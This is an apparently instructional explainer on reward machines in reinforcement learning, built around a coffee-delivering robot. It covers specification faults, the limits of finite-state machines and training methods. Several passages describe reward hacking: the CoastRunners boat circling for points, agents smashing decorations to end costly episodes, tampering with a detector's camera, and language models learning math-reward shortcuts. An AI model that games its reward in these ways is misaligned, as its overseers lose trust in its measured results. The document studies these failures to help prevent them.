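A smaller bonus doesn't always help. With a bonus of 0.1, the loop is worth 0.53 and the delivery 0.63, so the agent delivers. In the first building, where the clear path is 10 steps, the delivery is worth only 0.45 with the same bonus, so the agent goes back to collecting coffee. Raising the discount factor to make the agent more patient makes the problem much worse. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the loop with a 0.1 bonus is worth about 5, while delivering over the 6-step path is worth about 1.

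The designer can avoid all this by giving the bonus only on the edge from $u_0$ to $u_1$, which the agent takes once per episode. But if the machine also has an edge back to $u_0$, perhaps for spilled coffee, the agent may be able to gain reward by repeatedly spilling and refilling. The designer has to consider the total reward around any cycle the agent can repeat. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) avoids such cycles when generating random machines for its tests by ordering the states and attaching negative rewards to cycles that lead back. But a cycle with positive total reward isn't always a mistake. The simulated running robot from the first section gets a reward of 1000 for every lap, and its designers wanted as many laps as possible.

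The best-known accidental loop comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Dharna, Lu and colleagues describe it in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). In 2016, a team trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Boats also score by hitting targets along the course, and the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

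In reward-machine terms, the score was a single state with a loop that gave a reward for every target hit. To reward each of the three lagoon targets only once, the machine would need eight states, one for each possible set of targets already hit. Dharna and colleagues also blame the layout of the course. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if there had been no lagoon or if the targets had been elsewhere. So the same reward could have been harmless on another track, just as the missing decoration guard is harmless in a building where no decoration lies on a useful route.

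### An ending that saves the agent a cost

Many designers give a small penalty for each step to encourage speed. Suppose the reward machine for the coffee task subtracts 0.1 per step and ends the episode when the agent breaks a decoration, with no other penalty. A safe delivery takes 12 steps, over which the discounted penalties add up to 0.718, so it returns $0.314 - 0.718 = -0.40$. If the agent can reach a decoration on step 3, breaking it returns $-0.1(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = -0.27$. Standing still forever returns $-1$. The best policy is to walk straight to the nearest decoration and break it instead of delivering the coffee.

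The break-even cost here is about 0.07 per step. At 0.05, delivering returns $-0.05$ and smashing returns $-0.14$, so the agent delivers.

This fault is surprising because subtracting the same number from every reward is harmless in a task that never ends. Every policy loses 0.1 on every step, or 1 in total after discounting, so the ranking of policies stays the same. When episodes can end, the agent stops losing reward at the end, so the penalty gives it a reason to end the episode by any available means.

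The designer could remove the per-step penalty, since discounting already favours shorter routes. Alternatively, the designer could add a penalty of more than about 0.16, in this building, to the edge into the rejecting state. A third option is to continue the episode after the violation and keep subtracting 0.1 per step, in line with Adalat and Belardinelli's negative constant. Breaking a decoration then gives a return of $-1$, the same as standing still, and the agent has no reason to prefer it to a delivery.

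### A machine that is too strict

The faults so far all reward unwanted behaviour, but a machine can also fail to reward the behaviour the designer wanted. Suppose the designer writes the final guard as "coffee and office", meaning "at the office with the coffee". In this machine, "coffee" is the pickup event, not the lasting condition "holding coffee", so the guard is never true on this map. Every policy returns 0, so all of them tie for best and Q-learning has nothing to learn from. However long it trains, the agent will wander or repeat whichever action its code picks in a tie.

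More often, a strict machine rewards only one way of doing the task. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, using CraftWorld, the Minecraft-like grid from the previous section. Here the agent can build a rope bridge from wood and grass as well as the iron one. They used planning software to list the ways of completing a task, then built three types of machine. The first required a single fixed sequence of steps, the second followed a single plan but let the agent choose the order of steps where it didn't matter, and the third allowed every plan.

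The experiments covered three tasks with ten maps each, and every agent trained for 10 million steps. In all three tasks, the agents with the most permissive machine got the highest rewards, and those with a single flexible plan did better than those with a fixed sequence. The agents with the most permissive machine also took the longest to learn, especially in the most complicated task. A strict machine can therefore speed up training but lower the best result the agent can reach.

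The most complicated task was to collect either gold or a gem, and Varricchione and colleagues traced the agents' routes on one of its maps:

| Machine | Result from the same starting square |
|---|---|
| Every plan allowed | gem in 60 steps |
| Gem plan only | gem in 60 steps |
| Gold by rope bridge only | gold in 63 steps |
| Gold by iron bridge only | not finished after 10 million training steps |

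The agent took three extra steps with the rope-bridge machine because that machine rewarded a slightly worse plan. The iron-bridge result probably occurred because the agent never found the reward. Both results come from a single map, so the three-step gap is weak evidence of how much strictness hurts performance in general.

In their theory, the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good as the best policy under any machine built from one plan. It is the true best policy only if the designer's propositions cover the events along the quickest route. If there is no proposition for grass, the planning software can't include the rope bridge in its list, however permissive the machine is.

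An agent can fail to learn even when the machine is correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on their correct lap-running machine for 30 million steps, which took more than three days, and it never did better than random behaviour. A method that used the machine's graph learned to run about nine laps per episode. It is hard to tell from the agent's failures alone whether the machine is wrong or the algorithm is unsuitable. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that uses the agent's attempts to add detail to a vague task specification, but it cannot do this if none of the attempts succeed.

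### Errors that slow learning and differences that don't matter

If the designer accidentally writes $u_0$ twice, as two states with the same rewards and the same future, and the machine switches between them during the episode, the agent has more to learn. On a map of 100 squares, it now has to learn about 300 pairs of square and machine state instead of 200. Its best route is the same, but it may take longer to find. Removing a well-designed hint may also slow learning without changing the best route, and enough training makes up for either error.

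Other changes to the machine don't affect which policy is best. Giving a reward of 10 for a delivery instead of 1 multiplies every return in the basic coffee machine by 10, which doesn't change their order. The looser final guard from the first section is also harmless on the original map.

The rewards on individual edges can make a machine look faulty when it isn't. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a version of the coffee machine with potential-based shaping, in which the agent receives a reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before the pickup and 1.0 for breaking one after it. The best policy is unchanged, because this version adds exactly 0.9 to the return of every policy, including standing still. In the building above, the safe delivery returns 1.21, while breaking a decoration or doing nothing returns 0.90.

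| Change to the coffee machine | Best behaviour under the changed machine | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|
| No decoration guards in $u_1$ | breaks a decoration if it is on the shortest route | makes the fault more likely to appear |
| Penalty of 0.20 instead of ending the episode | breaks the decoration | makes the fault more likely to appear |
| 0.2 for every coffee pickup | collects coffee forever | makes the fault more likely to appear |
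| Cost of 0.1 per step, no penalty for a decoration | smashes the nearest decoration | makes the fault more likely to appear |
| Final guard "coffee and office" | every policy ties at 0 | none |
| Duplicate of $u_0$ | unchanged | makes up for the slower start |
| Delivery pays 10 instead of 1 | unchanged | same as before |

The table assumes that the agent can see everything relevant in its environment. If it can't, the machine state may be its only memory, and a machine that gives the right rewards can still leave out something the agent needs. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) has an example in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. A very small machine can predict the reward perfectly, with 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise, but it doesn't record which room the agent still has to check. A larger machine with the same rewards keeps that record, which the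 agent needs to act well.

When an error changes the best policy, the designer can measure how much reward the agent loses. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) compares the best policy for a learned machine with the best policy for the true one and reports the difference in average reward per step, called regret. Regret can also be measured in returns. In the missing-guard example, the agent's route earns 0 under the correct machine, while the best route earns 0.314, so the regret is 0.314. The agent that smashes the nearest decoration and one that stands still have the same regret, because the correct coffee machine also gives them 0. A designer who thinks a broken vase is worse than a missing coffee would have to build that preference into the machine used for scoring.

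### Why more training makes a faulty machine worse

A learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the return from the machine's rewards. Early in training, the agent isn't very good at this, so an agent with a faulty machine may behave well only because it hasn't yet learned to exploit the fault.

Take the machine that pays 0.2 for every pickup, with the office 6 steps from the coffee station. Suppose the agent has so far learned only to deliver. When it stands on the station with the coffee, it expects $0.9^5 = 0.59$ from walking to the office. Then, while exploring, it happens to step off the station and back on, and it gets another 0.2. Once its estimates have caught up, stepping off, coming back and then delivering looks to be worth

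$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.81 \times 0.59 \approx 0.66.$$

This is better than 0.59, so the agent makes the detour before delivering. But when it returns to the station, it is in the same state with the same estimates, so it makes the same choice again and stops delivering altogether. With more training, its estimate for the detour rises to 0.71, then 0.76, and eventually approaches 0.95. Someone watching the agent's reward would see steady improvement, even though deliveries had dropped from every episode to none.

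Experiments with ordinary reward functions have found the same pattern. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on a proxy, a measurable reward that stands in for the true goal, and tracked both the proxy and true rewards. In one Atari environment, both rewards rose at first, but further training then reduced the true reward. Larger networks also got more proxy reward but less true reward. Giving agents more precise actions lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Some of the drops in true reward were sudden. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that optimising a proxy tends to raise the true reward at first and then lower it, across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards.

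Neither of these used reward machines, but a reward machine is an ordinary reward function over pairs of environment and machine states, so there is little reason to expect different results. Methods designed for reward machines don't prevent the problem. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with counterfactual experiences, their method for reusing each step in every machine state, converges to the best policy for whatever machine the designer supplies, so if the machine is wrong, faster learning only leads the agent to the fault sooner.

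Stopping training early is a poor defence because the designer would need to know when the agent was about to find the fault, and can't tell this from the machine's own reward.

### Reward hacking

These faults are examples of reward hacking, where an agent gets more reward than the designer intended by exploiting a loophole. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes two forms. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In reward tampering, it interferes with how the reward is calculated. All four faulty reward machines for the coffee task lead to reward gaming, because the agent collects the reward without interfering with the machine. An agent would be tampering if it covered a decoration detector's camera, but not if the detector made mistakes without its interference.

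Reward hacking is still a problem in current systems. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that train on mathematical problems and learn shortcuts that raise the reward without solving the task. In those runs, the main direction of the updates to the model's parameters changed much more than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions taken from a clean reference kept performance on the task higher and delayed the shortcuts, but didn't remove them, because they still earned reward. With a reward machine, the designer can at least change the edge that rewards the wrong behavior, if someone notices it.

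### How much direct evidence there is

It is hard to find experiments that deliberately damage the guards or rewards of a correct reward machine and report what the agent learns. Varricchione and colleagues come closest, but they tested only stricter machines, which were produced by an earlier method rather than made wrong on purpose. Some researchers have given deliberately wrong advice to agents that learn their own machines, which is a different test. The thesis *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) described the security of reward machines as unexplored and proposed what its author believed to be the first attacks on them.

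The case for the four coffee faults therefore rests on arithmetic and convergence theorems, which are strong evidence about what the best policy is but weaker evidence about what a particular agent will do. A neural network trained for a limited time might never find the coffee loop, or might find a different fault first. A fairly small experiment could settle this by training agents on the office map with each damaged machine and counting broken decorations and deliveries over time.

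### Does an explicit structure prevent mistakes?

Reward machines should be easier to check than ordinary reward code, because anyone can read the states and edges. Someone who checks the coffee machine's six rows one by one has a good chance of noticing that decorations are missing from $u_1$, an omission that would be harder to spot in a long function with several flags. Still, Varricchione and colleagues, who work on reward machines, call writing one for a non-trivial task "challenging and prone to errors". No published study seems to have counted the mistakes people make when they write the same task in both forms, so the best evidence on whether reward machines contain fewer mistakes comes from related notations.

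In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTLf for continuous signals. Each person saw 30 games of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification of how the blue team could move. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win (a valid specification), whether some plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

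Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. A reward machine without a decoration guard has the same kind of flaw, because it permits something it should rule out. Participants were also almost as confident when wrong as when right. Experience with formal methods helped a little. Presenting the specification as indented English text or a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference.

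Writing specifications seems to be harder than reading them. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic before. Both groups made mistakes, most often when translating English into formulas, which is what a designer has to do. The study began after two of its authors attended a robot planning talk where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed an error in the speaker's introduction to the logic.

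A better notation helps. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) compared flat LTLf formulas with hierarchical ones, which split a task into levels. Twenty people with technical backgrounds answered four questions about each. They got 65.0% right with the flat formulas and 86.3% with the hierarchical ones, so about one answer in seven was still wrong with the better notation. The study left out people who did badly on the questions, so the true figures are probably lower for both.

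A reward machine's graph might do better than any of these, since it shows the order of events directly instead of through nested operators. The designer can also see a missing guard or a loop that gives reward, but can't tell from the graph alone whether a number is wrong. A penalty of 0.20 looks as reasonable as one of 0.25, and a step cost of 0.08 looks no worse than one of 0.05. To see that one value in each pair leads to broken decorations, the designer also needs the map and the discount factor. Adding subgoal rewards gives the designer more such numbers to get wrong. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where each added shaping reward is something new for the model to exploit.

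## Tasks that a finite-state machine cannot reward correctly

A reward machine's only memory is its finite set of states, so its rewards can depend on the history only through regular patterns. These patterns cover order, prohibitions and repetition.

A finite-state machine cannot reward some tasks correctly because they need a memory with no fixed limit. Other tasks need very little memory, but the discounted return doesn't measure what the designer wants, such as the chance that the agent succeeds.

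### Counting

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid with letters on some squares. The agent has to visit A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it visited A. The rewarded sequences are $A^N B C^N$, where $N$ varies from episode to episode.

No reward machine can reward this task correctly for every $N$. A machine with five states, for example, cannot distinguish all six counts from 0 to 5 visits to A, so at least two counts, say 2 and 5, leave it in the same state. If the agent then visits B once and C twice, it gets the same reward in both cases, although it has completed the task only if it visited A twice. A bigger machine has the same problem at a higher count.

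A finite-state machine can count up to a fixed limit, because the designer can give each count its own state. With at most 10 visits to A, the machine needs 21 working states: 11 for the counts from 0 to 10 before B, and 10 for the number of visits to C remaining. With at most 100 visits, it needs 201. A step limit on the episode also limits every count, so in practice the obstacle is often the size of the machine.

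In a harder version of the office task, the agent collects all the mail, makes one coffee for each person it has mail for, and delivers everything without breaking a decoration. The amount of mail is random. Bester and colleagues needed complex algorithms to generate the reward machines for this task. They describe such machines as difficult to specify and verify, and one wrong entry is easy to miss among hundreds of similar rows.

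### High return and high chance of success

Suppose a risky shortcut delivers the coffee on the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the episode without a delivery. A safe route always delivers it on step 3. The machine gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortcut has an expected return of 0.9 and the safe route returns $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the agent takes the shortcut and fails one time in ten. It prefers the safe route only if $\gamma^2 > 0.9$, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.949.

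This machine is fine if the designer wants coffee quickly and will accept some failures, but it is faulty if they want the most reliable delivery, even though nothing in its states, guards or rewards looks wrong.

In general, a shortcut that saves $k$ steps and succeeds with probability $p$ has the higher return whenever $p > \gamma^k$. The table gives the largest chance of failure that the agent will accept (calculated here as an illustration):

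| Discount factor | To save 2 steps | To save 10 steps | To save 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 65% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

A penalty for failure can also correct the choice, but as with the penalty for decorations, the right size depends on the building. Here it has to exceed 0.9, or about 3.7 if the safe route takes 7 steps instead of 3.

For a task that ends, the designer can set $\gamma = 1$. Each episode then returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected return equals the probability of success. The agent no longer has a reason to finish quickly, but the designer can add a step limit. Setting $\gamma = 1$ doesn't work for a task that never ends, because undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity.

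### Tasks that never end

"Patrol forever and avoid the hazard" is a condition on infinite traces. The usual tool for such conditions is a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite trace if it can take accepting edges infinitely often. For a patrol, the accepting edge completes a round. The sets of traces that Büchi automata accept are the omega-regular languages.

Training an agent on such a task can fail if it receives a fixed reward whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state, which is the obvious method. With a discount factor below 1, the policy with the highest return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the task. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hahn and others showed this failure in 2019. Their counterexample was to an earlier translation by Sadigh and others,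 who had hoped that maximising the discounted reward would also maximise the chance of success.

In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) adapt the counterexample to the office. A robot patrols rooms A, B, C and D, and a loose electrical wire hangs across the corridor between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by walking from A through D and C to B and then back the same way. It can also try to fix the wire, which destroys the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise lets it patrol in a short loop from then on. The reward machine gives a reward for each completed round, so the robot tries to fix the wire.

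If each corridor takes 5 steps, a short round takes 20 steps and a safe round takes 30. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 per round, the safe patrol is worth 2.87 and trying the repair is worth 3.63. Raising the discount factor doesn't help here, although it made the coffee agent more careful. Over a long run, the agent can complete 1.5 times as many short rounds as safe ones, and $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, so trying the repair is worth more for every discount factor below 1.

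The remedy is to rank the patrol above the reward. An omega-regular reward machine is a reward machine with some edges marked as accepting. The agent first maximises the probability of taking accepting edges infinitely often, then maximises the discounted reward among the strategies that achieve this. The safe patrol continues forever with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.8, so the agent chooses the safe patrol however large the reward for the repair is.

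Q-learning maximises a single number, so Hahn and colleagues combine the two goals by splitting each run into two phases:

- In the first phase, the agent collects the machine's rewards. After every step, the phase ends with probability $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the discount factor. On average this has the same effect as discounting.
- In the second phase, the machine's rewards stop. Each accepting edge ends the run with probability $1 - \zeta$ and pays a bonus $f$. A robot that patrols forever is certain to get the bonus eventually, while one that has broken down can't get it.

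The designer has to choose $f$ and $\zeta$, and the right values depend on the environment. In the illustration above, the robot prefers the safe patrol only if $f$ exceeds roughly 3.8, so the paper's default of 10 is enough. If the repair failed only one time in 20, $f$ would have to exceed roughly 29, and with the default the robot would try the repair. If some strategy satisfies the task with certainty, any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 will do. Otherwise $\zeta$ must be close to 1, because with $\zeta = 0.5$ a robot that breaks down after five rounds has already had a 97% chance of getting the bonus.

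Hahn and colleagues tested the method with tabular Q-learning on nine small examples. The patrol example had 876 combined states and trained for 350,000 episodes in less than three minutes. They checked that the learned values matched an exact calculation, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. They used different settings for different examples, so a designer can't tell from the results how to choose $f$ in an unfamiliar building.

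Ranking the goals also lets the agent put off the more important one. Hahn and colleagues describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 for choosing $a$ and nothing for choosing $b$, but has to choose $b$ infinitely often. It can choose $a$ a million times before it starts on $b$, and waiting longer always earns slightly more, so there is no best strategy. For the CoastRunners boat race, they propose counting the points from hitting targets only if the boat eventually finishes, which has the same problem. The boat could circle the lagoon until the remaining discounted points were negligible, then finish and still meet the requirement. The task would also need a deadline for finishing.

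*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, lets an agent collect rewards in exchange for promises about its future behaviour. For example, a robot that enters the dirty area of a laboratory promises to visit a decontamination station before it returns to the clean lab. An agent that breaks a promise gets the worst possible payoff, regardless of the rewards it has collected. Conditions on the past add no power here, because they can all be built into an ordinary Markov decision process, as the product does for reward machines. With promises, finding a near-optimal strategy takes at least exponential time in the worst case, and doubly exponential time if the designer writes the promises in temporal logic.

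### No reward machine works in every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that, in general, no reward machine can guarantee that maximizing the discounted return also maximizes the chance of success, even for the task "eventually reach the goal". They assume that the designer knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities, that the discount factor is below 1, and that the designer can't modify the environment. In their four-state example, for every reward machine there is some choice of the probabilities under which a policy that maximizes the discounted return is not the one most likely to reach the goal.

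In their example, the agent chooses once between a direct route and a waiting room. If the direct route always works and the agent can never leave the waiting room, the direct route is the right choice, so the machine has to give it the higher return. Now suppose the probabilities change slightly, so that the direct route occasionally leaves the agent stuck forever, and the waiting room has a tiny chance at each step of letting the agent through to the goal. Waiting is now the right choice, because the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually. But if the chance is small enough, the agent waits so long that discounting removes nearly all the value of reaching the goal, and the machine still gives the direct route the higher return.

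The effect is large even with moderate numbers. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal, $\gamma = 0.9$, and each step in the waiting room has a 1% chance of success. Waiting is certain to work eventually, but its expected return is only 0.08. A direct route with a 10% chance of success on the first step has an expected return of 0.1, so the agent prefers it.

More memory doesn't help, because the proof covers any discounted reward that depends on the history, including rewards that no finite-state machine can calculate. A similar proof covers safety tasks, in which the agent must never enter a bad state.

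Using the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted return solves part of the problem. If a machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after the agent reaches the goal, the expected average reward equals the probability of reaching it. A similar machine works for safety tasks. But for "visit B infinitely often", no machine that depends only on the labels works in every environment. An agent that keeps visiting B, but very rarely, satisfies the task with certainty. Its average reward can still be lower than that of an agent that usually visits B often but sometimes stops visiting it permanently. In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether building a different machine for each set of states and actions could solve this problem.

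Some methods, including one from the 2019 paper by Hahn and others, do preserve the best policies for temporal logic tasks. They change the environment or use more than one discount factor, and they work if a parameter is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so practitioners pick a value near 1 and hope it is close enough.

Alur and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a PAC-MDP guarantee for safety tasks, whatever rewards the designer uses. This guarantee bounds how often an algorithm produces a bad policy, and the bound depends on the size of the problem and the accuracy required but not on the transition probabilities. Some algorithms have this guarantee for discounted rewards.

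To see why, suppose a robot could wait forever in either of two rooms. One is safe, but in the other the floor has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing at each step. That floor is certain to collapse eventually, so the robot is certain to succeed if it chooses the first room and certain to fail if it chooses the second. But a robot that tries the second room for 10,000 steps has only about a 1% chance of seeing the collapse, so it usually can't tell the rooms apart. In the same year, Yang, Littman and Carbin published the broader result that no algorithm has this guarantee for any temporal logic task unless a fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has succeeded.

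A designer can often reward the coffee task correctly despite these theorems. The success or failure of "Deliver coffee within 100 steps" is known after at most 100 steps, and with $\gamma = 1$ a policy's expected return equals its probability of success. The theorems rule out only a reward that works for every possible set of probabilities, so a designer who knows roughly how long the safe route takes and how risky the shortcut is can often choose a discount factor that favors the right route in that building.

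### Machines with more memory

A counting reward automaton adds counters to a reward machine. Its edges can raise or lower a counter and test whether it is zero. For $A^N B C^N$, the automaton needs two working states and one counter, which goes up at each A and down at each C. The mail-and-coffee task needs three working states and two counters, however much mail there is.

The smaller graph doesn't reduce what the agent has to learn. The agent must track the counter values as well as the machine state, so two counters that run from 0 to 10 give 121 combinations for every square and machine state. Bester and colleagues' fastest method updates its estimates for every combination after each step. It needed fewer steps in the environment than the reward-machine methods, but the comparison disadvantaged reward machines by using a separate machine for each value of $N$. A single machine with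 a fixed limit could have covered all the values tested.

Adding counters also makes a machine harder to check. A program can follow the edges of a finite-state machine to find out whether any path leads to its accepting state. But a machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, so this question becomes a version of the halting problem, and no algorithm can answer it for every such machine.

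Pushdown reward machines add a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. This suits nested tasks, such as closing doors in the reverse of the order the agent opened them. The agent may need to see the whole stack to act well, and the stack can grow without limit. An algorithm can check whether a machine with one stack can reach its accepting state, but no algorithm can decide in general whether one such machine accepts everything that another accepts. A designer therefore can't always check a new version against an old one.

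*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) describes reward machines that can store values from events. They are specified in a language designed for checking running software. For example, a specification can store the distance $y$ that a robot moves north and then require it to move south by the same distance. The monitor tracks what the agent still has to do, as progression does for LTLf, but these remaining requirements can contain stored numbers, so there may be infinitely many of them.

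In one experiment, the agent read a number $N$ from 1 to 10 at square A, visited B and C, and then had to visit D $N$ times. The new machines handled every value. The counting automata failed above 3 only because Donnelly and colleagues had built them to accept no larger number. Up to that limit, agents using counting automata learned fastest when they also used counterfactual experiences.

Donnelly and colleagues also claim that to check whether the agent has visited A at least $M$ times, a counting automaton needs more branches as $M$ grows, because it can only test a counter for zero. But Bester and colleagues' definition allows a solution with the same number of working states for every $M$. The first visit adds $M - 1$ to the counter and each later visit subtracts 1 until the counter reaches zero, so a zero at the end means at least $M$ visits.

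Stored values can give a monitor infinitely many states, in which case tabular methods are no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. The experiments avoided this by using tasks with finitely many monitor states. Donnelly and colleagues leave open which questions about these monitors an algorithm can decide. Their optional progress reward can also encourage the wrong behavior, because it gives the agent a reward whenever the remaining specification changes. If the specification counts visits to A, every visit changes it, so an agent that can keep visiting A may collect more reward by doing that than by finishing the task. The repeated coffee bonus had the same problem, but here it is harder to notice because no edge in a graph shows the loop.

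### Machines that work with numbers

Other extensions use numbers in the rewards or guards without adding unlimited memory. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward depend on the agent's distance from its next target. The full definition of a reward machine already permits this, but the simple form gives only one number per label.

The first version gives a small reward $r$ whenever the agent gets closer to a target and a larger reward $R$ when it arrives. If $r$ is too large, the agent collects more reward by walking back and forth than by reaching the target. With one target, $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $r$ has to be below 0.21 to prevent this. If there are two suitable targets in opposite corners, every move brings the agent closer to one of them, so it can collect $r$ on every step and the limit falls to 0.1.

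Their second version subtracts the distance to the current target on every step. On a grid with no obstacles except the outer walls, the agent learned faster with either version than with ordinary reward machines and automatic reward shaping. But when it had to visit two or three targets in order, the agent settled on worse routes with the second version until Levina and colleagues raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 for two targets and 100,000 for three.

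They left the reason for future work, but a simple calculation suggests a possible explanation. Suppose the agent is next to target a, and target b is 10 squares beyond a. Once the agent steps onto a, the machine starts subtracting the distance to b, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted penalties total about 31. If the agent instead hovers near a forever, alternating between one and two squares away, they total only about 15. The agent therefore does better by staying off a unless the final reward exceeds about 46, or about 4,000 if b is 30 squares beyond a, which would explain why such large rewards were necessary.

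Signal temporal logic adds numerical thresholds and time windows to temporal logic, as in "within 10 seconds, come within half a metre of the desk, and stay there for 5 seconds". Alur and colleagues mention a translation into rewards that evaluates the formula over a fixed number of steps. A time window makes learning harder because the agent's state has to include whatever matters from the last several seconds. The designer also has more numbers to get wrong, and can't tell from the formula alone that a value is wrong, such as 5 seconds where 50 was needed.

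*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function by writing guards directly on the environment state, such as $2 \le x < 3$ for a position. Symbolic reward machines can therefore run in standard environments that don't report events, but they have finitely many states, so they can't count without limit either.

Checking the guards now requires a solver. With three propositions, a program can check that exactly one guard is true for each of the eight labels. A continuous position has infinitely many values, so the solver has to prove that every position satisfies exactly one guard. Krug and Neider restrict the guards to formulas for which a solver can always decide this. Their formal condition covers only overlapping guards that lead to different states, but a designer should also check edges that lead to the same state, since they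 may carry different rewards. Guards on raw coordinates are also harder for a person to review than guards with names like "office", because the reviewer has to compare the coordinates with the map.

If the designer supplies the machine, tabular learning keeps its usual guarantee of finding the best policy. Continuous positions generally require a neural network in place of the table, and Krug and Neider state that their method then has no such guarantee.

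## Training an agent with a reward machine

An agent can learn on the product alone, but Toro Icarte and colleagues describe three methods that also use the machine's graph. Counterfactual experiences (CRM) replay each step as if the machine had been in each of its states in turn. Hierarchical learning (HRM) trains a separate policy for each edge. Automated shaping adds rewards calculated from the graph. Tabular Q-learning on the product is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy for the machine, and this guarantee still holds with CRM or automated shaping, but not with HRM.

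### Q-learning on the product

Let $q(s,u,a)$ be Q-learning's estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in the pair $\langle s,u \rangle$. After each step, the algorithm updates the estimate for that step:

$$q(s,u,a) \xleftarrow{\alpha} r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a')$$

The arrow means the estimate moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the number on the right, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the step ends the episode, that number is just $r$.

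Suppose the agent in the corridor from the first section steps east into the office before it has coffee. It learns only that the office gives no reward in $u_0$. To learn what reward the office gives in $u_1$, it has to find the coffee and then find the office again, even though the machine already specifies that reward.

### Counterfactual experiences

CRM uses the machine to fill in the missing cases. After the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, CRM takes every working state $\bar u$ and looks up the next machine state $\bar u' = \delta_u(\bar u, L(s,a,s'))$ and the reward $\bar r$ that the machine would have given. It then makes the same update for each one:

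$$q(s,\bar u,a) \xleftarrow{\alpha} \bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',\bar u',a') \quad \text{for every } \bar u \in U$$

When the agent steps into the office without coffee, CRM also updates the estimate for making that step in $u_1$, where the step would have earned a reward of 1. If all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate for going east in $u_1$ rises to 0.5 before the agent has ever picked up a coffee.

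The convergence proof for Q-learning still holds with these replayed steps. The proof requires each experience to occur with its probability in the product. The only random part of a step in the product is the environment's move from $s$ to $s'$, which has the same probability whatever state the machine is in. Convergence still requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

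The argument fails if the machine state affects what actions do. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) study such environments in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. In one, a patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent visits certain gene sites in the right order, and then tend to improve. An automaton tracks the visits, and an observed step is valid evidence only for automaton states with the same dynamics. The office would have the same problem if a robot slipped more often while carrying a full cup and its environment state didn't include the cup. CRM would then use steps taken without coffee to predict what happens with coffee. Q-learning on the product would still work, because it learns about $u_1$ only from steps taken in $u_1$.

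CRM also needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. In the corridor, the agent used its policy for $u_0$ to choose to go east, and CRM used the result to improve its policy for $u_1$. Q-learning can learn this way. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns from actions chosen by its current policy, can run on the product but can't simply add the replayed steps to its data.

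The 2018 paper used an earlier version called Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate table or neural network for each machine state. QRM and CRM make identical updates when they use tables, but with neural networks, CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input, which is easier to program. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed a larger network, with three layers of 1,024 units, while QRM used six layers of 64 units for each machine state.

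### One policy per edge

HRM splits the task into smaller ones. For each pair of connected machine states $u$ and $u_t$, it trains a sub-policy, called an option, to move the machine from $u$ to $u_t$. A higher-level policy chooses which option to follow next. In the coffee-and-mail machine, for example, this policy decides whether to fetch the coffee or the mail first.

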